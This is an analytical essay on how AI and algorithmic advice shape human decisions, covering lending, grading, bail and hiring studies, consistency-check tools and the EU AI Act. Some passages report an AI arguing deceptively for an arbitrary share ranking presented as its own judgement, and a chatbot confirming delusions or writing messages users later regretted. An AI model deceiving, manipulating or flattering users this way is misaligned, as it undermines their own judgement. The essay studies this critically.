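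Suppose red scores lower a loan officer's approval rate from 60 to 55 percent. If she decides 200 cases a year, half of them with red scores, the difference in approval rates between the two halves has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so she could not detect the effect in her own records. A seller of the scores with 100,000 decisions from many banks could, because the standard error would be about 0.3 points.

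An influence can be unacceptable even when the person notices it. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, an American system that predicts whether patients who ask for opioids may be addicted. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises can become known as overprescribers, lose their licences and even be prosecuted. Doctors know about this pressure, but it still limits their freedom to follow their own judgement.

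Endorsement seems the best of the three tests, because it depends on whether Nora accepts the influence by her own standards. She might approve of the red scores if she believed she was too generous and wanted a reminder. But a person may endorse a new attitude only because the influence worked. After a year, Nora may think her distrust of the district comes from experience rather than from the scores.

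Her endorsement of the new standard means little unless she knows how far her approvals there had fallen and what had produced the high scores. Someone could tell her both, then ask whether she wants to keep the standard.

### Past decisions as a standard

Measures of self-consistency skip these questions and use a person's past decisions as evidence of her own standard. On such a measure, if Nora used to approve bakers like this one, the program seems to have pulled her away from that standard.

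The philosopher Eleonora Viganò (2023) gives a reason to be cautious in *The Right to Be an Exception to Predictions*. She writes about systems that recommend films, news or products based on people's past choices. Companies often vary the suggestions because variety pleases users and can raise profits. Viganò argues that users also have a moral claim to variety, because people can choose differently from what their past predicts, and a system that offers them only the predicted options does not treat them as individuals with that ability.

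By the same reasoning, a system that treats every departure from Nora's record as an error leaves her no room to change her mind. But Nora decides about other people, who have a claim to consistent treatment. In lending, the baker may have the better claim to be treated as an exception, because his score depends on how similar people repaid their loans. The argument also permits showing a prediction, as long as the prediction does not determine the decision.

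Nora's record may not be purely her own, either. After a year with the program, her past decisions reflect its influence, and a model fitted to them would build that influence into its advice. Judgements she recorded before seeing each score would be better evidence, but even these can drift, as the first answers of Glickman and Sharot's participants did. Decisions from before she used the program avoid this problem but may be out of date.

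### Influence that people noticed

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) measured people's decisions separately from their awareness of being influenced. The researchers asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank the shares of three anonymised drug companies, chosen so that any order was defensible. Each participant then discussed the ranking with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ranked the shares again. The AI argued for an order that the researchers had assigned in rotation, regardless of the participant's view, and presented it as its own judgement.

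For half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their job, income, household and values. The others heard arguments based on the same facts about the companies, without the personal references.

| | Without personal references | With personal references |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35% | 59% |
| Found the advice tailored to them (1 to 7) | 3.39 | 5.57 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
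| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |

The personal references also moved people's rankings further towards the AI's, but didn't detectably change how much people liked or trusted the AI, or how intelligent they thought it was. A company that judged the assistant by its users' ratings would have missed its effect on their choices.

Participants recognised the tailoring and felt more influenced. Rahman and colleagues rightly conclude that recognising influence is not the same as resisting it, but people also feel influenced and change their minds when they hear a good argument. Participants could not notice that the AI would have produced equally firm arguments for any other order. Telling them this and then asking whether they wanted their first ranking back would test whether they endorsed the change.

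The effect on decisions may also be narrower than the rankings suggest. Participants rated how likely they were to invest in each company from 0 to 100, with no real money at stake. After the conversation, the AI's favourite had gained 27 to 28 points relative to its least favourite, with or without personal references.

Rahman and colleagues also found that people who had disagreed more with the AI at the start moved further towards its ranking, yet were less likely to think it was right. They take this as a sign that scepticism does not protect people. But the finding compares averages, so the people who moved may not have been the ones who remained sceptical.

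### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for threats to autonomy in 1.5 million real conversations with the chatbot Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Because a transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for each problem.

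To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The table gives approximate rates from a summary by Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs some of the researchers.

| Potential problem | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
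| Distorted value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. About 1 in 2,100 conversations contained signs that someone had adopted a false belief, and about 1 in 5,600 contained signs that someone had acted against their values. Some people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs for value judgements.

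In most of the worrying conversations, people asked Claude what to do or whether they were wrong, and usually accepted the answer. Nobody tricked them, and Anthropic describes this as people voluntarily giving up their judgement. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, users approved of those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than average. Approval was below average where people seemed to have acted against their values, but not where they had adopted false beliefs.

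The rates for severe cases are uncertain because those cases are rare. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 1 in 1,300 rate. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe ones.

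The figures for value judgements also mostly measure how often people ask for moral verdicts, and defenders of deference would not count asking as a loss of autonomy. Someone who asks Claude whether she was unfair to her sister may want an outside view to weigh against her own.

The researchers also could not determine whether users' values shift unnoticed. They saw each conversation in isolation, so they could detect a change mainly when the user mentioned it. Finding no signs of distorted value judgements is therefore weak evidence that there were none. Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell why. Claude, its users or the choice of conversations to rate might have changed.

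### The EU AI Act

European law addresses both manipulation and overreliance. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that this ban applies only to significantly harmful techniques. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation. Recital 29, which helps to interpret the Act, adds that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

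The ban in Article 5 therefore depends on both whether people notice the influence and how much harm it does. An assistant that argues for an arbitrary choice between equally good shares is deceptive, but it would probably cause too little harm to be banned. The slow change in values that Buijsman and colleagues fear would probably not be banned either if it resulted accidentally from biased training data rather than from a manipulative or deceptive technique.

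The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under them.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, and remain aware of possible automation bias. The first two requirements are similar to what follows from Buijsman and colleagues' argument about competence.

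These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the new date is 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, it is 2 August 2028. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists credit scoring and employment screening among the stand-alone systems, so Nora's bank has about another year before the requirements apply.

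Knowing about automation bias may not prevent it. Vicente and Matute's warnings about AI errors had uncertain effects, and Rahman and colleagues' participants changed their rankings even though they felt influenced. A training session might teach Nora that people rely too much on risk scores, but it would not help her tell which of her scores are wrong.

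## How can a system help people check their own consistency without steering them?

A consistency check searches the judgements a person has already made for ones that conflict, and shows them the conflict without telling them how to resolve it. They can change a judgement, change the rule they thought they were following, or leave both alone and record why this case is an exception. If Nora had approved one bakery's loan and refused another bakery with the same finances, the check would show her the two files side by side without marking either decision as the mistake.

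Because the check needs no correct answers, people could use it for choices like the one between two kidney patients. For the same reason, it cannot detect a mistake that someone makes every time.

### Six essays and one conflict

Suppose Clara, a teacher, ranks six essays by overall impression. She also scores each one from 0 to 10 on two criteria, and decides that argument should count for 60 percent of the total and writing for 40 percent.

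| Essay | Clara's ranking | Argument | Writing | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 7 | 8.2 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 9 | 7.8 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 9 | 6.6 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6.8 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5.2 |
| F | 6 | 3 | 6 | 4.2 |

Clara's ranking of the six essays matches her weighted scores on 14 of the 15 pairs. The exception is that she ranks C above D, although D has the higher score. She could resolve this in three ways.

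She could change a judgement. After rereading the two essays, she may decide that D is better and swap them. Or she may find that she was too hard on C's argument and raise its score from 5 to 6, which lifts C's total to 7.2.

She could change her rule so that argument counts for 55 percent instead of 60. C would then score 6.80 and D 6.65, which puts C ahead of D and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged. She can't lower the weight much further, because below 50 percent B would overtake A.

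Or she could keep her ranking and her weights, and note that D ignored half of the question, which neither criterion covers. If another essay has the same fault, she should mark it down too, which means she is using a third criterion.

Swapping C and D affects two students, while changing the weights affects everyone whose essay she marks from then on. A program that picked one of these solutions for her would be deciding other people's marks.

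Even someone whose ranking contains no conflict has not fully specified a rule. *As simple as possible but not simpler in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) describes a method that turns a ranking into inequalities, one for each pair of neighbours. The same paper notes that more than one set of parameters may satisfy them. If w is the weight of argument, two of Clara's inequalities are:

A above B: 9w + 7(1 − w) > 7w + 9(1 − w), so w > 0.50

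C above D: 5w + 9(1 − w) > 8w + 5(1 − w), so w < 0.57

The other three hold for any weight in this range, so every weight between 50 and 57 percent reproduces her ranking. Suppose two more essays arrive. G scores 9 for argument and 3 for writing, and H scores 4 and 9. At 52 percent, H comes out ahead (6.40 to 6.12), but at 56 percent G does (6.36 to 6.20). Clara's first six judgements don't determine the order of G and H, so she should settle it herself.

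### Interactive Explainable Ranking

*Interactive Explainable Ranking* (Zhang and Davis, 2026) presents a tool that works much like Clara's exercise. The user moves between ranking the options, explaining the ranking with criteria and weights, and finding and resolving conflicts between the ranking and the explanation.

Most earlier tools calculate the ranking from the criteria and weights, so the ranking can never contradict them. With such a tool, Clara could put C above D only by adjusting her scores or weights until the essays changed places, and she might never notice that her overall impression conflicted with her stated rule. Zhang and Davis's tool lets people edit the ranking, criteria and weights independently, and displays any contradictions. They consider these contradictions useful because they may reveal a criterion the person has left out or an inconsistency in the person's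 reasoning.

Ranking many items by hand is slow, so the tool can also start from a guess, made by an AI or a calculation, about where each item belongs. The user still checks every ranking decision. Once Clara has sorted 100 essays, placing one more by repeatedly halving the list can take seven comparisons. If a guess puts it between two particular essays, she needs only two comparisons to confirm that. However, someone who sees a proposed position may accept it without much thought, as people do with other recommendations.

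Zhang and Davis tested the tool in three studies. In the first, the same people used both the new tool and a traditional ranking tool, and the new one seemed to help them rank more consistently. Some differences were statistically significant, but Zhang and Davis do not consider them conclusive because the sample was small. The other two were case studies of harder tasks, in which people ranked short films and graded open-ended student projects. Privacy regulations required the AI features to stay off during the grading, so the graders relied on their own comparisons, criteria and weights.

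The case studies suggest that the tool can handle work where people discover their criteria as they go, but the studies were qualitative and could not measure whether the grades improved. Zhang and Davis leave two tests for future work: using the tool over a whole semester, and removing its parts one at a time to see which matter.

"Consistent" is also narrower in this research than "self-consistent". It means that a ranking fits some weighted combination of criteria, and the tool helps people achieve that fit. Clara could reach a perfect fit by adding a criterion called "flair" and giving C a high score for it. This would be a rationalisation if she invented flair to remove the conflict, rather than a discovery of something she had always valued. She could find out which it was by scoring the next batch of essays for flair before ranking them.

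### Measuring conflicts and averaging them away

Researchers on decision-making had ways of checking people's comparisons long before this tool. *Boosting the Learning for Ranking Patterns* (2026) uses the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare criteria two at a time and a calculation turns the comparisons into weights. Since the comparisons may contradict each other, the method includes a consistency ratio:

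consistency ratio = consistency index ÷ random index

consistency index = (λ − n) ÷ (n − 1)

Here n is the number of criteria and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of comparisons. λ equals n when the comparisons are perfectly consistent and grows as they conflict. The random index is the average consistency index of tables filled in at random, which is about 0.58 for three criteria.

Suppose Clara considers argument twice as important as evidence, and evidence three times as important as style. To be consistent, she should rate argument six times as important as style, but she rates it only twice as important. λ is then about 3.14, the consistency index is 0.068 and the consistency ratio is 0.12, just above the usual limit of 0.10.

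Clara can see from the ratio that her three comparisons are inconsistent, but not which one to change. Changing any one of them would bring the ratio to zero, but the three possible changes would produce very different rules.

| Comparison she changes | Argument | Evidence | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument is six times as important as style, not twice | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Evidence is only as important as style, not three times | 50% | 25% | 25% |
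| Evidence is one and a half times as important as argument, not half | 33% | 50% | 17% |

A program that simply minimised the ratio would have no reason to prefer one row to another. Clara may have a strong one.

Another approach is to treat conflicts as noise and average them away. Gwern, in *Resorting Media Ratings*, offers a program for people whose ratings of films or books have clumped together near the top of the scale. The program asks them to compare items in pairs and works out new ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, in which each item has a strength:

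chance of preferring A to B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

If film A has a strength of 3 and film B a strength of 1, the user should prefer A three times out of four, so an occasional preference for B doesn't need to be explained as an error.

This suits a list of favourite films, where few people want to defend every comparison, but it would suit Clara less well. If she puts C above D because D left half of the question unanswered, the model would treat her best-supported judgement as a random error and partly override it.

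### Reporting a person's past errors

When the correct answers later become known, a system can also compare a person's judgements with them. *Debiasing judgmental decisions by providing individual error pattern feedback* (Balla and Setzer, 2025) describes a system that stores an expert's estimates, looks for patterns in the errors, such as forecasts that are regularly too high, and reports them to the expert. The expert then decides whether to take these patterns into account in later estimates.

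Their argument for leaving this to the expert starts from earlier work by Blanc and Setzer on companies' cash flow forecasts. Automatically correcting the experts' usual errors improved the forecasts overall, but the largest corrections produced both the greatest improvements and the greatest deteriorations, because the statistical model also changed estimates that had been right.

To test the idea, Balla and Setzer asked 97 students to estimate the populations of countries, the lengths of rivers and the heights of mountains, with a map to help on each question. The students also gave a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the answer. After 15 questions, 51 of them saw their mean percentage error:

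mean percentage error = average of (estimate − correct answer) ÷ correct answer × 100

They also saw the correct answer beside each of their own, and whether their range had included it. The other 46 saw a page with only an invitation to take a break. Everyone then answered 15 new questions.

Suppose Omar takes part and answers five questions each about mountains, populations and rivers. On average, he is right about mountains and populations but overestimates river lengths by 60 percent, so his mean percentage error is 20 percent. An automatic correction would divide all his later estimates by 1.2, which would leave his river lengths 33 percent too high and make his mountain heights 17 percent too low. If Omar notices that the rivers are responsible, he can divide only those estimates by 1.6.

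Balla and Setzer conclude that students applied the feedback selectively and reduced their overall bias and error. The experiment cannot show how much of this improvement came from students learning about their own pattern of errors, because the same page also gave them 15 correct answers. Someone who learns the true length of the Hudson has a better starting point for estimating the length of the next river, whatever their average error was. A third group that saw only the correct answers would separate the two effects.

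The formula can also show a tendency that a person doesn't have. If Omar estimates one river at twice its true length and another at half, his errors are +100 and −50 percent, so the system would report that he overestimates by 25 percent on average. A positive estimate can be more than 100 percent too high but never 100 percent too low, so wild guesses pull the average upwards. Feedback about a person's own record still depends on how someone chose to summarise it.

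Unlike a consistency check, which only compares Omar's answers with each other, the system can reveal that he always overestimates rivers. However, it is useless where nobody learns the right answer.

Balla and Setzer review earlier studies that support asking people to reflect instead of correcting them. In an experiment by Goodwin, forecasters who had to state a reason for each adjustment to a forecast became more accurate. This is some evidence for the third option in Clara's example, since writing down why a case is an exception may improve the judgement.

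### Similar past cases

A system could show people their own most similar past cases while they are deciding, instead of looking for conflicts afterwards. Nora, looking at a new bakery, would see the last few bakeries she assessed and what she decided about each. She would also see the details of each case, so she could check whether an old decision depended on something the new bakery lacks.

*CoGrader* (2025) describes a grading tool with a related feature. A teacher chooses one project report as a high benchmark and another as a low one, then compares further reports with them on each criterion. Because the teacher picks the benchmarks, the tool does not have to select a relevant old case. But CoGrader also uses a language model to grade the reports, so a teacher who uses the whole system compares her work with the AI's assessments as well as her own benchmarks. If her grading improved,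 we could not tell whether the benchmarks had caused it.

To test retrieval, researchers would need to show one group of people their own earlier cases and another group someone else's, then have both groups judge new cases alone. They should also vary whether people see the old cases before or after recording their own view, because the experiments on tilted lines suggest that people tend to stick to an earlier answer.

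### The person's own model as a second opinion

A system could also show people the answer given by a model of their own judgement. Such a model often predicts slightly better than the person it imitates. After Clara enters her own mark, for example, the system might display "your usual weighting gives this essay 6.6".

Podium, a ranking tool by Wall, Das and colleagues, lets users drag the rows of a table into the order they prefer, then infers how much weight they gave each column. It shows the position its model gives each row beside the position the user chose. Someone ranking cars may learn that fuel economy hardly affected their choices, although they would have called it their main concern.

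In Balla and Setzer's review, the best evidence for showing people a model of their own judgement comes from a study that also gave them other help. Sengupta had people screen job candidates and told everyone how an expert committee had rated the candidates. One group performed better after also receiving information about their own decision strategy, scores for their consistency, and the strategy the committee had used for similar jobs. The improvement may have come from seeing their own strategy or from seeing the experts' strategy, and only the first explanation would support showing people a model of themselves.

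Blanc and Setzer go further and propose that, after the expert submits a forecast, the system show what it would be without the expert's usual errors. The expert can then adopt or edit the corrected forecast. This is more useful where outcomes are known, but it exposes the expert to the pressures that come with a recommended number. A model that only reproduces a person's usual rule creates the same pressures in a milder form.

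### Choices hidden in the check

A consistency check can steer people even though it recommends nothing, because someone has to decide what counts as a conflict, which conflicts to show and how much effort each response takes.

A weighted sum can make a coherent preference look like a contradiction. Suppose Clara values balance and ranks an essay that scores 7 for both argument and writing above one that scores 10 for argument and 4 for writing, and also above one with those scores reversed. Her first choice requires argument to carry less than half of the total weight, and her second requires it to carry more than half. No weights can satisfy both, so a tool that uses only weighted sums would report a conflict. Yet Clara has followed a simple rule of judging each essay by its weaker side. The 2019 paper on multiple criteria avoids this problem by letting criteria interact, so that being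 good at both can count for more than the sum of the parts. Its method is harder to explain to a user, which is a drawback in a tool meant to help people understand their own reasoning.

The definition of similarity matters just as much for retrieval. Essay G scored 9 for argument and 3 for writing. If the system looks for the closest argument score, it retrieves A, Clara's favourite. If it looks for the closest writing score, it retrieves E, which she ranked fifth. If it combines the two scores using the usual straight-line distance, it retrieves D, which she ranked fourth. All three rankings are her own, but comparing G with A, E or D could lead her to quite different marks.

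Clara cannot examine all 1,770 pairs of her 60 essays. Suppose that, by her own criteria, she has marked ten essays too low and ten too high, and that she changes her mind about four in every ten essays she reviews. If she reviews all 20, she raises four marks and lowers four. If a university that fears complaints shows her only the ten she marked too low, she raises four and lowers none. The university has then raised her marks overall by choosing which essays she reviews, even though she made every change freely.

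Choosing cases for review by how far a person's judgement differs from a machine's steers people in a similar way. The University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* describes a proposal from a paper by the law professor Eric Posner to give exams a second look when the grader and an AI differ sharply. A University of Cambridge report suggests the same for essays, although its researchers consider AI alone too shallow and inconsistent to grade undergraduate work and warn that relying heavily on it would make grades more uniform. A second look may catch real mistakes. But if the AI overrates polished prose, teachers will keep reconsidering the low marks they gave to polished essays and never the high ones. Choosing pairs by the majority's view in the apartment-price experiment had the same weakness.

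A system can also steer people by making some responses easier than others. If Clara can swap two essays with one click but has to type a paragraph to justify an exception, she will make fewer exceptions than she thinks are justified. A designer could require a short reason for every response, including a swap.

Designers can reduce the other kinds of steering, though not eliminate them. They can show conflicts in both directions, publish the rule that selects them and let Clara change what counts as similar. They can also mix in pairs that do not conflict, so that being shown a pair does not imply she made a mistake. Designers can then use the non-conflicting pairs to estimate how often she changes her mind simply because she looked again. If she reverses a decision in 10 percent of the non-conflicting pairs and 30 percent of the conflicting ones, a second look alone would account for about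 a third of her reversals on the conflicting pairs.

### Advisers that make the same mistakes

People may also trust a check for the wrong reason when it is built from their own past. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested how people respond to an adviser whose errors resemble human ones. To find out which cases most people get wrong, they first had 305 people judge 50 cases in one of three tasks: whether someone in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted a second date.

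The researchers then built decision aids that were equally accurate overall but wrong about different cases. Some were wrong on cases that most people get wrong, some on cases that most people get right, and some at random. Another 596 people answered each question, saw an aid's answer and could change their own. They learned the correct answer to each of the first 25 cases, so they could find out how good the aid was.

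| | Aid with human-like errors | Aid with opposite errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the person's first answer | 26% | 57% |
| Person switched after a disagreement | 43% | 26% |
| Person switched to the aid's answer, as a share of all cases | 11% | 15% |

People also rated the aid with human-like errors as more useful and more predictable. They estimated its accuracy to be about 6 percentage points higher than the other aid's, although the two were equally accurate.

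People's caution towards the aid with opposite errors was partly justified, because its mistakes fell on cases that most people find easy, so they could often recognise them. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues estimated that when this aid contradicted people, they accepted its advice about 36 percent of the time when it was right and 12 percent when it was wrong. For the aid with human-like errors, the figures were about 47 and 34 percent, so people were worse at telling its good advice from its bad. The aid with opposite errors improved people's accuracy slightly more, but it fell further short of what it could have achieved, because they rejected so much of its correct advice.

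The human-like aids copied the average person's mistakes, whereas a model of the judge copies the individual's own and so resembles that person much more closely. The experiment did not test whether people would trust such a model even more, but its limits as an adviser follow from how it works.

Suppose Ruth overvalues apartments beside the subway by $50,000. A model fitted to her past prices overvalues them by the same amount, so on a typical day it agrees with her, and her error stays at $50,000 however much she trusts it. An adviser who undervalues those apartments by $50,000 would seem unreliable to her, but giving that adviser's figure a weight of only 0.2 would reduce her error to $30,000.

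## How can a system give advice without taking over the judgement?

A model built from Ruth's own prices repeats any mistake she always makes, so she will sometimes need advice from elsewhere. To keep such advice from replacing a person's judgement, designers have tried changing when it appears, how much it reveals and what form it takes.

A design can reduce overreliance just by making people ignore advice, so a fair test must include cases where the advice is right. Suppose a program contradicts Nora's first view of 100 loans and is right about 60 of them. If she gives way 70 percent of the time, regardless of who is right, she accepts 42 corrections and resists 12 mistakes, so she ends up right about 54 loans. A design that halves how often she gives way also halves the mistakes she accepts, from 28 to 14. But she also rejects more good advice, so she ends up right about only 47 loans.

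### Advising only in some cases

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, reanalysed data from an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release. In 66 percent of cases, people's own first predictions were at least as accurate as an algorithm's. Noti and Chen therefore built a system that shows the algorithm's estimate only when it seems likely to help.

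The person makes a prediction first. A second program then compares that prediction with the algorithm's estimate and the facts of the case, using 6,250 predictions by earlier participants to determine whether the algorithm is probably closer to the truth. If so, the person sees the estimate and can revise their prediction. Otherwise, their prediction stands.

Noti and Chen tested this with 1,096 online workers, who each predicted the risk posed by 50 defendants. They scored each prediction as 1 minus the square of the error. A prediction of 30 percent for a defendant who does break the terms has an error of 0.7 and scores 0.51. The table counts a defendant as "high-risk" if the prediction was above 30 percent.

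| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score | Weight of advice when shown | Law-abiding defendants rated high-risk | Defendants who broke the terms rated low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | none | 53% | 36% |
| After every prediction | 0.770 | 0.32 | 38% | 42% |
| After randomly chosen predictions | 0.755 | 0.77 | 39% | 44% |
| When the second program expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.81 | 23% | 51% |
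| Whenever it really was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 0.79 | 20% | 38% |

The last row relies on knowing what the defendants later did, so it is only an upper limit on what selection could achieve. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

Selective advice beat constant advice by a small margin. In 1,000 such defendants, of whom about 326 would break the terms, people with selective advice would wrongly rate about 100 fewer as high-risk but miss about 30 more who would go on to break the terms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to detain someone needlessly.

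Selective advice reduced the algorithm's overall influence only slightly. People saw the estimate in 37 percent of cases and gave it a weight of 0.81 when they did, which averages about 0.30 over all their predictions, compared with 0.32 for constant advice. Selection mainly shifted the influence to cases where it was more likely to help. Noti and Chen also found that people who received random advice gave it more weight the less often they saw it.

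People who saw the algorithm's estimate every time began to predict like the algorithm. It never put anyone's risk at zero, and they almost stopped doing so too, even though they always recorded their own view before seeing the estimate. People without advice predicted zero risk in 10.5 percent of cases, and those predictions were more accurate than their average prediction. Among people who received selective advice, the share of zero predictions was 11.0 percent.

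Noti and Chen also compared the distribution of all of people's first predictions with that of the algorithm's, using a measure that is 0 when the two are identical. The measure was 0.92 for people without advice, 0.32 with constant advice, 0.47 with selective advice and 0.52 with random advice. Random advice limited imitation about as well as selective advice did, so both probably reduced it by showing people the algorithm's predictions less often.

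Some imitation may have been sensible, because the algorithm predicted better than unaided people. However, Noti and Chen found that imitation made people's first predictions only slightly more accurate. The experiment had no later phase without advice, so it cannot show whether the imitation lasts.

### Advice for the cases people find hard

A system can also help with difficult cases by changing what it recommends. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) asked 1,083 people to hire the good candidates among 25 invented job applicants. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60 percent of those in sales and 40 percent of those in communications. Someone who made the best use of either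 role or personality type alone would be right 76 percent of the time.

The algorithm that was most accurate on its own recommended hiring every type except A. But it recommended type E only because of the engineers, whom people would hire anyway. Fewer than half of the type E applicants for the other two roles were good. Another version therefore ignored the engineers and recommended rejecting type E as well. Two other versions gave no advice on types B and C, for which the applicant's role was a better guide.

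| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best for all applicants | 76.2% |
| Best for all applicants, silent on types B and C | 78.8% |
| Best for sales and communications | 81.6% |
| Best for sales and communications, silent on types B and C | 80.1% |

The most successful version always gave advice, although its lead over the last version could be due to chance. A perfectly rational person using the last version would have judged 24 of the 25 applicants correctly. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that people do worse when the recommendations follow a more complicated rule.

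The best version has a hidden risk because it recommends rejecting type E engineers, all of whom are good, and relies on people to overrule it. Participants could do so easily because they knew these engineers were good and could see the algorithm's rule. But a recruiter who fears the consequences of departing from a recommended default might reject them. Noti and Chen's system avoids this problem because any estimate it shows is the algorithm's best guess. They kept the program that chooses when to advise separate from the algorithm so that the aim of influencing people would not distort the estimates.

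### Saying less

More information can lead to worse decisions if people give it the wrong weight. Suppose an AI estimates that an applicant has a 60 percent chance of repaying a loan, but Nora's own estimate from the file is lower. If she gives the AI's estimate too little weight, she rejects him. If the AI shows her only "above 50 percent", she has to treat him like the average applicant in that group, whose chance might be 80 percent, and that may be enough to change her mind.

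In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested this with 149 American loan specialists who had 12 years' experience on average. Each specialist made ten decisions per condition on real past applications and earned a bonus for each correct decision.

| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's exact percentage | 70% |
| Whether it was above 30 percent | 69% |
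| Whether it was above 50 percent | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70 percent | 67% |

Only the 50 percent cut-off clearly helped, as the theory had predicted. Correct approvals and correct refusals earned the same bonus, so someone relying on the AI alone should switch from refusing to approving at 50 percent. Specialists also decided about three seconds faster with this cut-off than with the exact percentage.

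However, the AI alone would have been right 82 percent of the time. It had all the information the specialists had, and their own reading added nothing to its prediction. The shorter message therefore improved people's decisions by bringing them closer to the AI's. In real lending, an officer may know something the AI does not, such as that the applicant has just lost his job. She then has good reason to overrule a score of 51 percent, but perhaps not one of 95 percent, and she can't tell the two apart from the shorter message.

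Choosing the cut-off is also a value judgement. Nora accepts at most a 10 percent risk of default, so she needs to know whether an applicant's chance of repaying is above 90 percent, not 50. When Dreyfuss and Hoong let the specialists choose, 69 wanted the exact percentage, 45 wanted a yes-or-no message with a cut-off they set themselves, and 35 wanted no AI at all. Many chose a cut-off above 50 percent, perhaps because lenders learn to look for clearly good applicants. Letting people set the cut-off would leave this judgement to them, but might lose the gain in accuracy.

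### Judging before seeing the advice

Asking people to decide first is one of the oldest remedies for overreliance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it as a form of "cognitive forcing", adding steps that make people think before they accept an answer. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait or ask for it. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But people disliked the designs that worked best, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy effortful thinking.

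Later work suggests that answering independently before seeing advice helps with the current decision more than it preserves independent judgement in future ones. In the experiment that Noti and Chen reanalysed, people predicted best when they recorded their own view before seeing the algorithm's. In Noti and Chen's own experiment, people who were constantly advised also judged first every time, but they still came to imitate the algorithm.

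Dreyfuss and Hoong varied the order too and found no consistent effect on the loan specialists' decisions. But the AI's signal came first in only a tenth of cases, or about 600 decisions, so they could easily have missed a difference of three percentage points.

Order mattered much more in a study of shopping. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. For each product, participants read the seller's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. The researchers reversed the judgements in some summaries, for example changing "easy to use" to "difficult to use".

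The summary shifted people's opinions in its direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by 0.4 when it came after them. A negative summary shown first lowered ratings by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by only 0.3. The seller's description may already have made people favourable, leaving little room for ratings to rise. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

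People also seemed unaware of some of this influence. In about 28 percent of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had influenced them more. The opposite happened in about 5 percent. However, a reader may find the reviews more helpful because they gave better reasons, while knowing that the summary had a larger effect.

Wang and colleagues suggest that websites could show the summary after some reviews. This would reduce the influence of good summaries as well as bad ones. A real summary may draw on thousands of reviews, and someone who reads four first could dismiss it because of one angry customer. The experiment had no correct ratings, so it shows how to reduce a summary's influence but not whether this improves people's choices.

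### Options, cues and evidence

A randomised experiment with doctors gives a reason to doubt that offering several options leaves people more room to think than offering a single answer, which they may be tempted to copy. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to treat imaginary patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose how much fluid to give or remove and how much of a drug to give to raise blood pressure. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

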